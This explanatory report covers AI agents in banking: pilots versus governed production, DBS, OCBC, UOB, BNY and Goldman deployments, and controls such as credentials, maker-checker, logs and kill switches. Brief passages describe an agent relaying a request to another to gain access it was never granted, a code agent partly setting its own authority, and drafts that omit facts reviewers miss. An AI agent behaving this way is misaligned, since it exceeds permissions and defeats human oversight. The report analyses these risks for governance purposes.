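# AI agents in banking: supervised pilots and governed production use

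## What a banking agent is, and how a supervised pilot differs from governed production

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans steps towards a goal and uses tools, such as databases or payment systems, to carry them out. Reuters (2026) reported in June that financial firms already use agents for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work. Some of this work ends in a consequential action, such as releasing a payment or refusing a loan. An action is consequential if it moves money, changes a customer's rights or access, creates a legal or regulatory record, or is hard to reverse.

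A bank can try an agent in a supervised pilot, a limited deployment in which people review the agent's work while the bank decides whether and how to use it. Governed production is ongoing live use with an accountable owner, enforced limits, monitoring, records and a tested way to stop the agent. People may still approve some of the agent's actions.

### How an agent works

Most current agents run on a large language model, which takes in text and produces text that other software turns into action. Suppose a customer disputes an £85 card charge from a shop she says she has never visited. The bank's software gives the model a goal (resolve the dispute), the bank's rules and a list of available tools. The model produces a plan and a first request, such as looking up the transaction. The software sends this request to the card system with a credential, a login or digital key that identifies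 the requester and its permissions. When the card system returns the record, the software passes it to the model, which produces the next step, perhaps a search for earlier purchases at the same shop. The cycle repeats until the agent reaches the goal, hits a limit or hands the case to a person.

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) defines agentic AI by the same cycle, in which the system breaks an objective into smaller tasks, calls tools, observes the results and revises its approach. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) adds that an agent keeps track of its progress between steps. Larger systems divide the work among several agents, which pass results to one another. Han uses "orchestration" to mean which agents act, in what order and with what information. He treats it as a hidden layer of policy because rearranging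 the agents can change the financial outcome even when the model stays the same.

Older kinds of automation would handle the £85 charge differently. Fixed-rule software might refund every dispute below £10 and send the rest to staff, following steps a programmer wrote in advance. A scoring model, trained on past transactions with known outcomes, would estimate the probability of fraud and leave the decision to a person or another program. A chatbot would explain to the customer how to file a dispute. An agent can use the rule and the score as tools, and a chatbot becomes an agent once the bank lets it block the card. According to Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, the main change is in the scope of automation, because earlier systems automated a rule or a prediction, while agents increasingly work through a whole sequence of tasks.

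An agent's credential matters from the start because it determines which systems the agent can reach and whose identity appears in the log. The agent may have its own account, work under the login of the employee it assists, or act on a permission the customer has given.

### Four levels of authority

Han distinguishes four levels of authority: assist, recommend, act with approval, and act autonomously. In the card dispute, an agent that may only assist retrieves the record of the charge and the customer's recent purchases, and an employee works out what to do. An agent that may recommend also proposes a refund and gives reasons, but the employee decides and enters the refund herself. An agent that may act with approval prepares the refund and posts it once she agrees. An autonomous agent posts the refund and closes the case alone.

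A bank can set these levels separately for each action. It might let the agent issue small refunds on its own, because a mistake costs little, but require a person to approve every rejection. A wrongful rejection leaves the customer without her £85, and she may not know how to challenge it.

Han's reason for separating the levels is the evidence that a bank needs afterwards. A credit agent that summarises an applicant's file leaves the decision with a human reviewer. If the same agent, on the same model, may deny the loan, the bank has to be able to explain and reconstruct the denial, perhaps months later. Han writes the shortfall for a single decision, which he calls the Verifiability Gap, in a form that simplifies to

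G = max{0, ρ(A) − V}

Here A is the authority that the agent exercised, ρ(A) is the amount of verification this authority requires, and V is the verification that the bank's retained evidence can supply. If V is large enough, the gap is zero. Both ρ(A) and V depend on who is checking, by what standard and how long after the event, so a bank cannot calculate the gap until it has settled those points. If a bank lets its disputes agent pay refunds instead of only recommending them, but does not change the logs, ρ(A) rises while V stays the same. A gap can then open even though the agent performs as well as before.

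V can also fall when the bank has changed nothing. Suppliers update their language models on their own schedules, and Han argues that an update can prevent a bank from recreating an earlier decision. He therefore wants banks to renew an agent's authorisation whenever the model, the orchestration or the retained evidence changes materially. This is one researcher's framework and has no regulatory force, but its four levels are convenient for comparing deployments that banks describe in very different words.

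### Supervision and governance are separate

Authority concerns what the agent may do, while the terms for human oversight describe what people do. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, a person watches the agent and can intervene, but does not approve each action. The Cambridge Centre's glossary adds a term for less autonomy, "human support", where the AI recommends and the person decides, and one for full autonomy, "human-out-of-the-loop". Han's top level includes both watched and unwatched agents. (The section on the United Kingdom covers the UK regulator's own scale of autonomy.) Watching helps only if the person can act in time, and someone who notices a wrong payment after the money has left the bank can do little to stop it.

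One bank may use several forms of oversight at once. Nishant Taneja, head of credit risk at the Canadian digital bank Tangerine, said more than 90% of decisions in areas such as retail credit are AI-based, with very little human involvement, according to the South African news site IT-Online. He said the bank has deliberately kept people in the loop for high-risk portfolios. He was speaking of AI in general, which includes scoring models.

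Close supervision does not by itself make an agent well governed. In a pilot, three employees might check every refund that the agent proposes, while the agent runs on a developer's login with access to the whole card system. Its £100 limit may exist only as a sentence in its instructions, which a language model can fail to follow, and nobody may have agreed who would switch it off on a Saturday night. A production agent, by contrast, can have a named owner, a limit that the payment system enforces and a stop procedure that staff have rehearsed, and still need a person to approve each payment. The bank may keep that requirement permanently, because a wrong payment is hard to recover.

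Several banking and security terms describe the governance side.

**Maker-checker** is the rule that whoever prepares a transaction may not also approve it. It normally relies on two people with separate logins. If an agent prepares a refund under the login of the employee who then approves it, the log shows one identity in both roles, and the bank has unintentionally lost the separation. A second agent could act as checker, but two agents running on the same model may well make the same mistake.

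**Least privilege** means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The disputes agent needs to read the disputed transactions and post refunds up to a limit, but it does not need to change a customer's address.

A **runtime check** automatically tests an agent's proposed action against the bank's rules before the agent carries it out. For example, it might confirm that a refund does not exceed the original charge.

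A **kill switch** halts an agent or returns its work to people. Returning the work is harder, because when a disputes agent stops with several hundred cases open, somebody has to know which refunds it has already posted and who will take over the remaining cases.

**Model risk management** is a bank's process for listing, validating and monitoring the models it relies on. Han argues that for agents, banks should govern the whole arrangement of models, tools and hand-overs. On that view, a bank that validates only the language model has examined one component of the system that acts.

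The table compares a typical supervised pilot of the disputes agent with the same agent in governed production.

| | Supervised pilot | Governed production |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One kind of dispute, for a trial period | Every kind of case the owner has authorised, with written exclusions |
| Users | A few trained employees | The whole disputes department, or customers directly |
| Data | Past cases, or a small share of live ones | Live customer records, under the bank's ordinary privacy and retention rules |
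| Permissions | Read-only access, or sometimes a borrowed login | The agent's own credential, with least privilege and limits that the bank's systems enforce |
| Approval | People review all or nearly all of the work | Written rules set out which actions need a person, by type and amount |
| Monitoring | The project team reads results and collects comments | Continuous measurement of errors and staff corrections, with thresholds that trigger a response |
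| Change control | Developers adjust the model, instructions and tools as they learn | Any material change needs new tests and a new authorisation |
| Records | Enough to judge the trial | Inputs, tool results, versions and approvals, sufficient to reconstruct a decision |
| Fallback | Staff are still doing the job in the usual way | A tested kill switch, and staff who can take the work back |
| Accountability | The sponsor of the project | A named owner who answers for the outcomes |

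Real deployments mix the two columns, and a careful bank will bring much of the right-hand column into its pilot. During a pilot, the bank can fall back on the old process because it is still running beside the agent. Fallback gets harder if the agent succeeds, because after two years of production the staff who knew the old process may have moved to other work, a danger the Cambridge Centre lists as "collective forgetting". People also catch many of the agent's errors during a pilot, which limits what the results prove about production.

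*Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) supports much of the right-hand column. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published it for consultation in June. The 12 practices include clear responsibility throughout the institution, risk assessment at the outset and afterwards, continuing monitoring, and human oversight suited to the risk and autonomy of each use. They are non-binding, and institutions can choose among them, with lighter versions for smaller institutions and less risky uses.

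Six facts best show where a deployment falls between a supervised pilot and governed production: what the agent may do alone, who approves its other actions, whose credentials it uses, how the bank stops it, what the bank records, and what evidence of its performance the bank has published.

### How common agents are

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the Cambridge Centre surveyed 352 financial firms, made up of 203 fintechs (younger, digital-first companies) and 149 traditional institutions. It found that 52% were actively adopting agentic AI, with 29% piloting it and 23% at the later stages that the survey calls "scaling" and "transforming". Both shares are of all respondents, although the Reuters report's wording, 23% "of them", could be read as 23% of the adopters. *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), a news item from the centre's parent school, Cambridge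 Judge Business School, describes the 52% as "already experimenting". This is a weaker claim than "actively adopting", and it fits the firms running pilots, which make up more than half of the group.

Traditional institutions trailed fintechs, 45% to 57%. Almost all of the difference was in pilots, since 25% of fintechs and 23% of traditional institutions had gone further. The traditional group was not limited to banks, because the survey also covered insurance, payments, capital markets and other parts of finance. Firms volunteered to take part and assessed their own progress, and 37% of them had fewer than 50 employees. The Cambridge Centre warns that firms already engaged with AI may have been more likely to respond.

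The second survey covers only banks. FT Longitude, the Financial Times group's commissioned-research business, questioned 300 banking leaders in 31 countries for *Why AI at Scale Needs Governance at Speed*. The software company SAS announced the results on 22 October in *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026), and its German release of 12 November names Microsoft as its strategic partner in the study (SAS, 2026). SAS and Microsoft sponsored the work, and both sell products to banks that want to run or control AI. They have a commercial interest in a finding that adoption has outrun governance, which is a reason to look closely at what each question measured.

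| | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | FT Longitude for SAS and Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 352 financial firms of many kinds | 300 banking leaders |
| Countries | 151 jurisdictions, counting the vendors and regulators surveyed alongside the firms | 31 |
| What counts as adoption | Piloting, scaling or transforming | Reported use of agentic AI |
| Result for agents | 52% (29% piloting, 23% beyond) | 41% |
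| Governance | Separate questions on AI in general | 18% have fully operational, embedded AI governance; 42% lack defined kill switches |

The 41% is close to Cambridge's 45% for traditional institutions, though IT-Online's account of the findings doesn't separate pilots from production. The Cambridge Centre also cites a survey by the chip maker NVIDIA, another vendor, which found that 42% of financial institutions were using or assessing agentic AI and 21% had agents in production. Across the three surveys, which had different samples, between two-fifths and a half of institutions had some involvement with agents. In the two that report later-stage use separately, the share was between a fifth and a quarter.

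The 42% figure in the FT Longitude survey concerns kill switches for AI models generally, not just agents. These switches deactivate models that cross preset boundaries, and 299 of the 300 banks use AI of some kind in credit and risk decisions. Most of the models may be scoring models, so the figure does not mean that 42% of banks with agents are unable to stop them. Similarly, the 82% of banks outside the 18% figure include some with partly built governance processes, so they do not all lack governance. However, 92% of respondents reported at least one large language model developed or running outside their formal governance framework.

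A separate poll supports the concern about kill switches, though it needs similar caution. Wolters Kluwer, another vendor to banks, asked 230 US banking professionals in which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* reports that 34% chose kill-switch protocols and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. The headline adds these two figures together, and a bank may still have some measures in the area where it is least prepared.

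Far fewer banks give AI agents full autonomy than use them. Only 10% of the FT Longitude respondents said AI makes credit or risk decisions autonomously at scale today, while 76% expect it to by 2031. Gong considers bounded autonomy the most plausible near-term outcome, with agents working as supervised assistants, monitors and tightly limited executors inside human decision processes. Neither survey measures how many agents are in governed production. Cambridge's "scaling" measures how widely a firm uses agents, not who owns them or how they are stopped, and the 18% with embedded governance may not be the banks that use agents.

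## Singapore's banks: agents that prepare work for staff to approve

The banks in *The rise of the 'digital colleague'?*, a July 2026 survey by The Business Times, regard their agents as anything from sophisticated assistants to "digital colleagues". Among them are Singapore's DBS, OCBC and UOB, which are redesigning client onboarding, wealth advice, compliance and know-your-customer checks around agents. Know-your-customer checks establish who clients are and whether their money is legitimate. Bryan Keasberry of Fenergo, which sells compliance software, told the newspaper that many banks still run their AI in controlled pilots. He expects it will be harder to use AI where its output affects a client's risk rating or due diligence.

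Private banks have a strong reason to start with onboarding. WealthBriefingAsia reported that long waits have troubled them since Singapore tightened its money-laundering rules, and a prominent case added to the pressure. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, wants private banks to open accounts within a month by the end of 2026, down from a median of about six weeks. The Association of Banks in Singapore suggests using AI or agents to document where a client's wealth came from.

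### Wide use and narrow authority

In August 2026 DBS extended a group of credit agents from a pilot of 150 employees to about 1,500 relationship managers and credit risk managers, according to finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers*. The agents perform more than 70 tasks using annual reports, industry research and internal records, and they draft the credit memo, the document that requests approval for a corporate loan. Staff then refine the draft or ask the agents for more research. This is production use in the sense that a large workforce uses the agents on real cases, but the agents do not approve or refuse loans. DBS aims to cut the time spent on this work by at least 30%. The work takes up to 40% of a relationship manager's time, so meeting that target would save the managers who spend the most time on it about 12% of their week.

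The label "agentic" is also a poor guide to how much authority an assistant has. DBS (2026) announced in July that DBS Joy, its assistant for business customers, had become "fully agentic" for 350,000 users in Singapore, but the examples it gave were look-ups, such as whether a payment had gone through. The bank planned to let digibot, its assistant for individuals, block and replace cards from the fourth quarter. Blocking a card would be a consequential action. DBS says both assistants act only on instructions from logged-in customers, so the customer authorises the action without an employee's involvement.

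In The Business Times' *AI agents not something to be 'let loose' on customers' life savings*, UOB's chief financial officer, Leong Yung Chee, said the bank has about 300 data, analytics and AI use cases, including 30 live internal bots that work as agents. The agents help staff with know-your-customer and money-laundering screening, fraud detection and customer service. DBS has more than 430 AI use cases and 2,000 models, according to The Business Times' *The next phase of innovation in banking*. These totals don't show what any one agent may do on its own.

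A bank reported to be deploying a tool may not be using it yet. The Business Times' *UOB to deploy A*Star AI model Meralion for customer interactions* reported in November that UOB was deploying a tool that prompts relationship managers during client calls. The Straits Times' *UOB to use A*STAR’s multilingual AI tool to guide SE-Asia relationship managers* described an early version, shown in a mock call, that the bank hopes to introduce in 2027. When the employee in the mock call failed to verify the client's identity properly, the tool flagged the missed check and suggested what to say. This reverses the arrangement at DBS, where employees look for gaps in the software's work.

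OCBC first tested its wealth app, in which two AI avatars talk to customers about their investments, with about 50 invited clients and some employees, according to The Straits Times' *OCBC rolls out AI avatars, to hire 600 more relationship managers*. Computer Weekly's *OCBC rolls out AI avatars for wealth management* reported that the avatars are allowed to draw recommendations only from OCBC's own research, but can help customers with simple transactions such as buying shares. This small test may therefore come closer to a consequential action than a drafting tool for 1,500 bankers does.

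### How an agent drafts a source-of-wealth report

Bank of Singapore, OCBC's private banking arm, has published the most detail about a single workflow, the writing of source-of-wealth reports. These reports explain how a client became rich and what evidence supports that explanation. The bank uses them when it takes on a client and again at periodic reviews. Relationship managers used to write each report after reading hundreds of pages of tax notices, company filings, property valuations and payslips. In October 2025 Bank of Singapore (2025) announced that an agent, the Source of Wealth Assistant (SOWA), now writes the draft.

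Suppose a prospective client says she has S$15 million, of which S$3 million is savings from her salary and S$12 million came from the sale of a logistics company. The published accounts suggest the following sequence:

1. The relationship manager collects her documents and uploads them.
2. SOWA extracts the relevant facts and figures. An AI model that reads images handles scanned pages.
3. It compares her account with benchmarks from the bank and OCBC, such as typical salaries and company revenues, to test whether it is plausible.
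4. It writes a report in the bank's standard format. A second agent, the Proofreader, checks the facts and whether key statements cite a document.
5. It identifies missing information, perhaps a sale agreement without its annexes, and prompts a follow-up.
6. The relationship manager checks and edits the draft, then submits it.
7. Internal review teams assess the report as part of the bank's controls against money laundering.

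Bank of Singapore's *Case study* (July 2025) describes the Proofreader's proof of concept, an early trial of whether the idea works. OCBC's *Driving customer centricity through AI, Digital and Data* describes the prompts for missing information. The bank says there that SOWA can "autonomously execute tasks within governed boundaries", and that relationship managers and compliance teams keep responsibility for judgment and final approval.

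| Question | Published answer for SOWA |
|---|---|
| What may it do alone? | Extract and compare information, write the draft, identify gaps and prompt follow-ups |
| Who approves the rest? | The relationship manager edits and submits the report, and internal reviewers assess it. Staff give final approval |
| Whose credentials does it use? | Unpublished. The bank says only that the information stays on its private cloud |
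| How does the bank stop it? | Unpublished for live use. During the proof of concept, a committee of senior staff set the criteria for going ahead or stopping |
| What does the bank record? | Citations for key statements, and feedback from staff. It has not said whether it keeps the agent's draft beside the edited version |
| What evidence of performance is there? | Time savings and a description of errors in the proof of concept, without error rates |

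On Han's scale, SOWA mostly assists, but it moves towards recommending when it assesses whether the client's story is plausible, because that is much of what the reviewers have to decide. The unanswered question about credentials matters less for SOWA than for a payment agent, but it still matters because SOWA reads sensitive files and draws on data from across the OCBC group.

### Ten days, or one hour

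Bank of Singapore says SOWA cut the time needed for a report from 10 days to one hour, which is a reduction of almost 99% if a day means eight working hours. Its case study three months earlier gave a saving of 20% to 50% in drafting time.

The tool may have improved between the two announcements, or the bank may have measured different things. OCBC has not defined either figure, so the ten days could include time a manager spent on other work, and the hour could start only after someone has gathered and uploaded the documents. OCBC's wording also varies. In one place it says the tasks took "up to 10 days", and in OCBC (2026), a July announcement, it gives an average of 10 days.

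It is also unclear when SOWA left its pilot. OCBC's *Private Banking* puts the launch in June 2025, but the 10 July case study describes a proof of concept nearing completion. There may have been a limited launch first. An outsider cannot tell which tests SOWA had to pass before relationship managers began using it for live clients.

The tool has probably kept changing since. OCBC says the agent continually refines its behaviour from past inputs, and the case study describes plans to retrain it on feedback from managers and reviewers. Retraining could correct recurring mistakes. But if the bank treats drafts that passed review as good examples, the model could learn to repeat omissions that nobody noticed. OCBC does not say how much the agent may change before someone has to test and authorise it again.

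### What a reviewer can miss

There is a reasonable case that SOWA is low-risk. It cannot open an account, at least two groups of people see its work, and a bad draft does no harm if one of them corrects it. The proof of concept gives this case some support, because reviewers from financial crime compliance and from the control staff who work close to the business caught invented statements (hallucinations) and reported them so that the team could improve the model.

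The same trial showed why the reviewers were needed. SOWA hallucinated in both simple and complex cases. It identified the main events correctly in straightforward cases but missed subtleties in complex ones. It also struggled with poor scans and with financial reports in unfamiliar formats.

Omissions are harder to catch than invented facts. Suppose the draft on the logistics client correctly states that her company sold for S$12 million and cites the sale agreement, but leaves out a shareholder register on page 214 of the upload. The register shows that she owned only 40% of the company, so her share was S$4.8 million and S$7.2 million of her wealth is unexplained. A proofreading agent that tests each statement against its source could pass this draft. So could a runtime check of the kind MAS proposed in July (covered in a later section), because SOWA is allowed to submit drafts for review.

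The reviewer would have to notice that a fact is missing from a fluent, well-organised report. A manager who wrote the report herself had to go through the file and might have come across the register. One who starts from a finished draft has less reason to look for it. Ruth Yeo, a relationship manager at Bank of Singapore, said her task now is to "verify the uploaded details and refine the writeup". If she spent the whole advertised hour on a 300-page file, she would have 12 seconds a page. The time saving comes largely from people reading less, so it cannot be evidence that they still find what they used to.

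The internal review team is a second chance to catch the omission, provided that its members open the original documents. Bank of Singapore has not said whether they do so in every case. If they read only the report and the documents it cites, both human checks depend on the agent's selection. (The evidence on approval without real scrutiny belongs to the section on the Financial Stability Board.)

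The bank has answers to these concerns. Its reviewers scored drafts for completeness, accuracy, relevance, explainability and use of industry benchmarks, and the scores improved over several rounds. The project team considered adding a page where managers would verify the extracted data before using it. According to The Straits Times (2025), OCBC also has a central system that monitors all its generative and agentic models for accuracy, consistency and hallucinations. Bank of Singapore also says that manual reports had their own inconsistencies and missing information, and that SOWA reduces these problems. That may well be right, and a standard format makes it easier for a reviewer to see that a whole section is missing.

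UOB's answer, given by Leong, is that "accountability cannot be outsourced". Leong said that if an AI adviser causes a loss, the customer will sue the bank rather than the software company. That gives the bank a reason to be careful, but it doesn't help an employee find the shareholder register.

Bank of Singapore has not published the figures needed to judge whether SOWA is safer than the manual process it replaced. It has not released the trial scores, the rate of hallucinations and omissions, the share that the Proofreader catches, how often reviewers return a report, any audit comparing SOWA's reports with manual ones, or an error rate for the manual process. DBS's rollout announcement for its credit agents gives a target for time saved but no error rate.

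### When agents also check the facts

OCBC has since extended the approach from one report to much of the onboarding process. Its HELIOS platform, announced in July 2026, starts work before the relationship manager has met the prospective client. It has five agents, according to The Business Times' *OCBC to cut wealth onboarding to 15 business days with agentic AI*. One researches the prospect, one identifies gaps in the profile, one looks for other prospects among the person's associates, and one checks the others' work. The fifth will monitor existing clients and should be ready by the first half of 2027.

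OCBC said in The Asian Banker's *How is OCBC using agentic AI to cut private banking onboarding times?* that HELIOS can gather at least 70% of the required information before the first meeting. The checking agent looks for inaccuracies, unreliable sources and hallucinations. OCBC told The Business Times that this agent will verify most of the information and a human will check the rest. Loretta Yuen, the group's head of legal and compliance, said in The Straits Times' *Singapore banks using AI to vet private banking clients, speed up onboarding* that a human is always involved and that staff remain accountable for every decision. Both statements can be true, because a person may decide every case while relying on facts that only software has checked.

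One of OCBC's examples shows how much the selection of facts can matter. A prospective client with a past drug-related offence and a prison term at first appeared to fall outside the bank's risk appetite. HELIOS found that the person had later founded a pharmaceutical company and done charitable work, and passed this context to human reviewers. This context may have made the assessment fairer, but it also made the client look more acceptable, so a reviewer would need to know whether the agents had searched as thoroughly for unfavourable facts.

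Jan Ondrus, a professor of information systems at ESSEC Business School, told The Straits Times that such systems can confuse people with similar names or draw wrong conclusions from fragments of information. He said the wealthiest clients are often the least visible online, so the real test is whether the system treats missing information as a reason for more human scrutiny or as reassurance.

The compliance department, which built HELIOS, now also passes promising prospects to relationship managers as sales leads. Jason Moo, Bank of Singapore's chief executive, sees an advantage in this because compliance staff could build their standards into the system. But the department may now have to object to a client that it suggested using its own tool. OCBC has not said whether separate compliance staff handle the leads and the reviews.

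The results published so far cover speed and volume. OCBC says accounts can now open in a median of 15 business days, although Yuen described that figure as a target. In the five months to late July, more than 100 relationship managers used HELIOS and about 50 clients joined through it. DBS said that AI had helped it halve its onboarding time and take on 20% more wealthy clients in the first five months of 2026. UOB can open simple private banking accounts in seven days. None of the three banks reported with these figures how many clients later turned out to have a problem that the checks should have found.

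## BNY and Goldman Sachs: agents inside core operations

BNY, formerly Bank of New York Mellon, holds assets and settles payments for other financial firms. It looks after $59.4 trillion for clients and handles $2.5 trillion in transactions a day, according to Microsoft's May 2026 case study, *The making of a Frontier Firm*. Its agents repair payments and software code, so they work closer to the movement of money than the report-writing agents in Singapore. Unlike Bank of Singapore, BNY has disclosed that its agents sign in with their own credentials. Much of the detail comes from Microsoft, which sells BNY cloud computing and AI tools and has an interest in presenting the work as a success.

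### What a "digital employee" does

BNY uses the term "digital employee" for a group of agents that do one defined job under a human supervisor. BNY's *AI In the Next Phase*, from late 2025, describes digital employees as having "distinct personas, credentials and supervisors". Microsoft says each also has an avatar and an employee number in the corporate directory. Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) also mentions email addresses and performance reviews. On a Wall Street Journal podcast, BNY's chief executive, Robin Vince, described one nicknamed Payment Pete. It has a login, can operate the bank's systems and has a human manager who is responsible for its training and quality control, according to El Economista's *Bancos de Wall Street aceleran uso de asistentes digitales* (2026).

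The bank's first dedicated payment agent repairs addresses. Missing country codes and malformed addresses used to force staff to correct thousands of payments a day by hand. BNY had tried bots that followed a fixed script, but maintaining them took so much effort that staff were in effect doing two jobs. The agent works in four steps:

1. It reads the supplier's address on a cross-border payment, which might say only "York".
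2. It asks a mapping service whether this York is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia.
3. It validates the country code.
4. It submits the corrected payment to a person for review.

On Han's scale, this agent acts with approval. BNY kept the agent's task narrow because a misrouted payment can freeze a billion-dollar transfer. The review still matters because a country code can be valid but belong to a different place named York than the one intended.

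Another digital employee handles clients' questions about payments. If a fund manager in Hong Kong emails at 2 a.m. New York time about a transfer that hasn't settled, the agent judges the urgency, collects records from several systems and drafts a reply. A human manager reviews the draft before it goes out.

The agents that work on code may have more authority. Microsoft's *Meet the inaugural class of the Frontier Firm AI Initiative* describes a digital engineer that scans BNY's code for possible improvements and can "write and implement" them when the issue is simple. "Implement" could mean that the agent changes live software by itself, or that it submits a change for an engineer to accept. If no engineer has to accept the change and the agent decides which issues are simple, it partly sets its own authority. Even a small change to the code that formats payment messages could affect every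 payment that passes through that code.

### What the number of agents leaves out

BNY had deployed "dozens" of digital agents by July 2025, according to *BNY embraces AI with deployment of digital agents* (McDonald, 2025). CIO Dive reported the figures from BNY's October earnings call, and Boardroom Alpha reproduces the bank's January results presentation. *BNY’s AI Strategy Signals a New Era of Platform Banking* (PYMNTS, 2026) covers the April call. *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (PYMNTS, 2026) is the source of the November figure.

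| Date | Digital employees | AI solutions in production |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Dozens | – |
| October 2025 | Over 100 | 117 |
| January 2026 | 134 | 160 |
| April 2026 | Roughly 140 | About 220 |
| May 2026 | Nearly 140 | – |
| November 2026 | – | More than 400 |

Two undated counts are higher. Microsoft's page on the Frontier Firm initiative gives 150, and The Daily Upside's *Agentic AI Arrives in Advisor Offices* reports 160, citing a conference talk by Ben Harrison of BNY Pershing, which serves brokers and investment advisers. These may be later figures, but the January presentation also gave 160 as the number of AI solutions, so someone may have confused the two measures.

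The two columns measure different things. BNY's *Technology & Innovation* includes predictive analytics and anomaly detection among its AI solutions, and neither needs an agent. More than one in three employees has built a custom agent on Eliza, the bank's internal AI platform, according to Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward*. With about 48,000 staff, that is roughly 16,000 people. BNY could therefore accurately report about 140 agents or many thousands, depending on what it counts.

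None of these totals shows how much authority the agents have. The address agent, whose work a person approves, counts the same as the digital engineer, which may not need approval. The totals also don't show volume, because one agent may handle ten cases a week and another several thousand a day. Barclays says it processes about 120,000 client emails a day through Anthropic's Claude, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026). That figure is more informative than a count of agents, but it doesn't show how many emails the model misread.

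The number of digital employees at BNY does not show how many jobs AI has replaced. The bank's human workforce fell from about 53,400 in 2023 to 48,100. But its chief financial officer, Dermot McDonogh, said the fall was "not really anything to do with AI yet" when asked in January what the 134 digital employees meant for costs, according to NASCUS's *Digital Employees, AI Bootcamps* (2026).

BNY does not appear to have published an error rate for any digital employee. Microsoft reports that payment checks that once took five or six minutes now take under 30 seconds, and that open payment investigations fell by nearly 80%. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) repeated the 80% figure in October, but it drew on Microsoft's case study, so it isn't independent confirmation. Without a starting number or a period for the fall, an outsider can't tell whether fewer payments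 are going wrong or staff are closing cases sooner.

It is also unclear whether the 30 seconds includes the human review. If it does, the reviewer sees each payment only briefly; otherwise, the saving in staff time is smaller than it looks. At 30 seconds a payment, an agent working around the clock on one payment at a time could correct 2,880 a day. Reviewing each for another 30 seconds would take 24 hours of staff time, or three eight-hour shifts. To use the agent at full speed, a bank would have to pay for those reviewers or accept lighter review.

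BNY's managers can spot trouble on a live dashboard that shows the volume processed, cycle times, missed transactions and the outcomes of approvals. The payments team noticed that reviewers were returning some of its agent's responses. Microsoft attributes this to habits reviewers had kept from the old process, rather than to mistakes by the agent. It reports that the team responded with "coaching, recalibration, retraining", but does not specify whether the team retrained the agent or the people. Microsoft's explanation may be right, but returned work is one of the few signs that reviewers are exercising judgment, and a team that wants its agent to succeed has a reason to blame the reviewers. Someone outside the team could check a sample of the returned cases to establish whether the agent had made mistakes.

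### Why an agent needs its own login

Daniel, a payments clerk at an imaginary bank, lets an address-repair agent work under his login. The log shows 400 corrections in his name, 12 of which sent money to the wrong country. The bank can guess from the timing which corrections the agent made, but it can't prove it. Daniel is allowed to release payments of up to $1 million, so the agent can too, although it only needs to edit addresses. The bank can't lower the login's limit or block the login without also stopping Daniel from doing his job.

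Having its own login gives the agent a separate audit trail and lets the bank limit or block it without affecting Daniel's access. It also preserves maker-checker. These benefits depend on how the bank manages the credential from creation to revocation.

The bank should issue each agent a credential for one stated task, with a named owner and an expiry date. The software around the model should hold the secret key, because a model that can read the key may copy it into an email or a log. Employees should not be able to sign in as the agent, or the bank will be unable to tell their actions from the agent's. At BNY, a proposed agent goes through a 16-step process of review boards, compliance gates and model risk evaluations before production. BNY has not said at which step it issues a credential or who decides what it can access.

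Daniel's agent needs to read payments in the repair queue, edit the address and country fields, and submit the result for review. The payment system should block the agent from changing the amount or account number, or releasing the payment. A speed limit is also useful. At 30 seconds a payment, an agent with a faulty rule would mishandle up to 120 payments if no one noticed for an hour.

Agents that work together can get round such limits. El Economista reports that BNY's digital employees can communicate with one another. In Daniel's bank, an agent that answers clients' questions might not have permission to change a payment, but it could send the request to the address agent. If the address agent makes the change without checking where the request came from, the first agent has gained access that the bank never gave it. The payment system therefore needs to check that both the agent that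 started the request and the agent carrying it out have permission to make the change.

The log should link each action to the agent's identity, the person or agent that requested it, the data before and after the change, and the reviewer. It should also include the model version, because a login identifies only the account. BNY designed Eliza to work with models from several suppliers, and PYMNTS reported in November that the bank uses Claude in operational workflows, so an agent with the same employee number could run on one model in March and another in November. Managers can follow performance on the dashboard, but its totals don't show why one payment went to Australia. According to PYMNTS, brokerage regulators want agents' decisions recorded.

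Disabling an agent's login may not be enough to withdraw it, because an open session or a temporary key can keep working until it expires. The bank has to cancel those too, stop any scheduled tasks, and find the payments that the agent has changed but nobody has reviewed. It should keep the agent's log and never give its employee number to a new agent. If the agent's owner changes jobs, the bank also needs to assign a new one. BNY's talent team is developing a "Digital Employee Agency" to handle onboarding, scorecards and eventually structured offboarding when a better version arrives. That would cover planned retirement, but BNY has not described an emergency stop, which has to work within minutes at any hour.

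Putting agents in the staff directory has a practical advantage, because banks already have routines for granting access to new employees and removing it from leavers. The comparison has limits, though, and the section on the Financial Stability Board covers withdrawn advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees". A new employee takes weeks to hire. BNY is exploring a tool that would record an employee's workflow and draft instructions for a new digital worker in about an hour. If the tool works, the bank could create agents faster than its managers can keep track of their access. (The section on the United Kingdom covers registers of agents.)

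### Goldman Sachs: a plan without a launch date

Goldman Sachs has announced agents for comparable work, but there is no clear evidence that they are live. In February 2026 Marco Argenti, its chief information officer, said the bank had spent six months developing agents with engineers from Anthropic. The agents would account for trades and transactions, and vet and onboard clients. OODA Loop's *Goldman Sachs is tapping Anthropic’s AI model to automate accounting, compliance roles* quotes him as saying the work was "in the early stages". He expected a launch "soon" but declined to give a date.

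Agents in both jobs could take consequential actions. If Goldman's books show a purchase of 10,000 shares and the other party's show 1,000, an agent might only gather evidence about which is right, or it might also correct the entry, which changes a financial record. Likewise, an onboarding agent might only summarise a client's documents, or it might open the account. Goldman has not said which of these actions its agents will be allowed to take.

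American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding* reports that Goldman would pair Claude with rules systems and human oversight to handle work that produces many exceptions. In such a design, fixed rules could match the records that agree and the agent could investigate the rest. The account of this pairing comes from a summary that the publication labels as AI-generated with editorial review, and it doesn't specify who would approve what.

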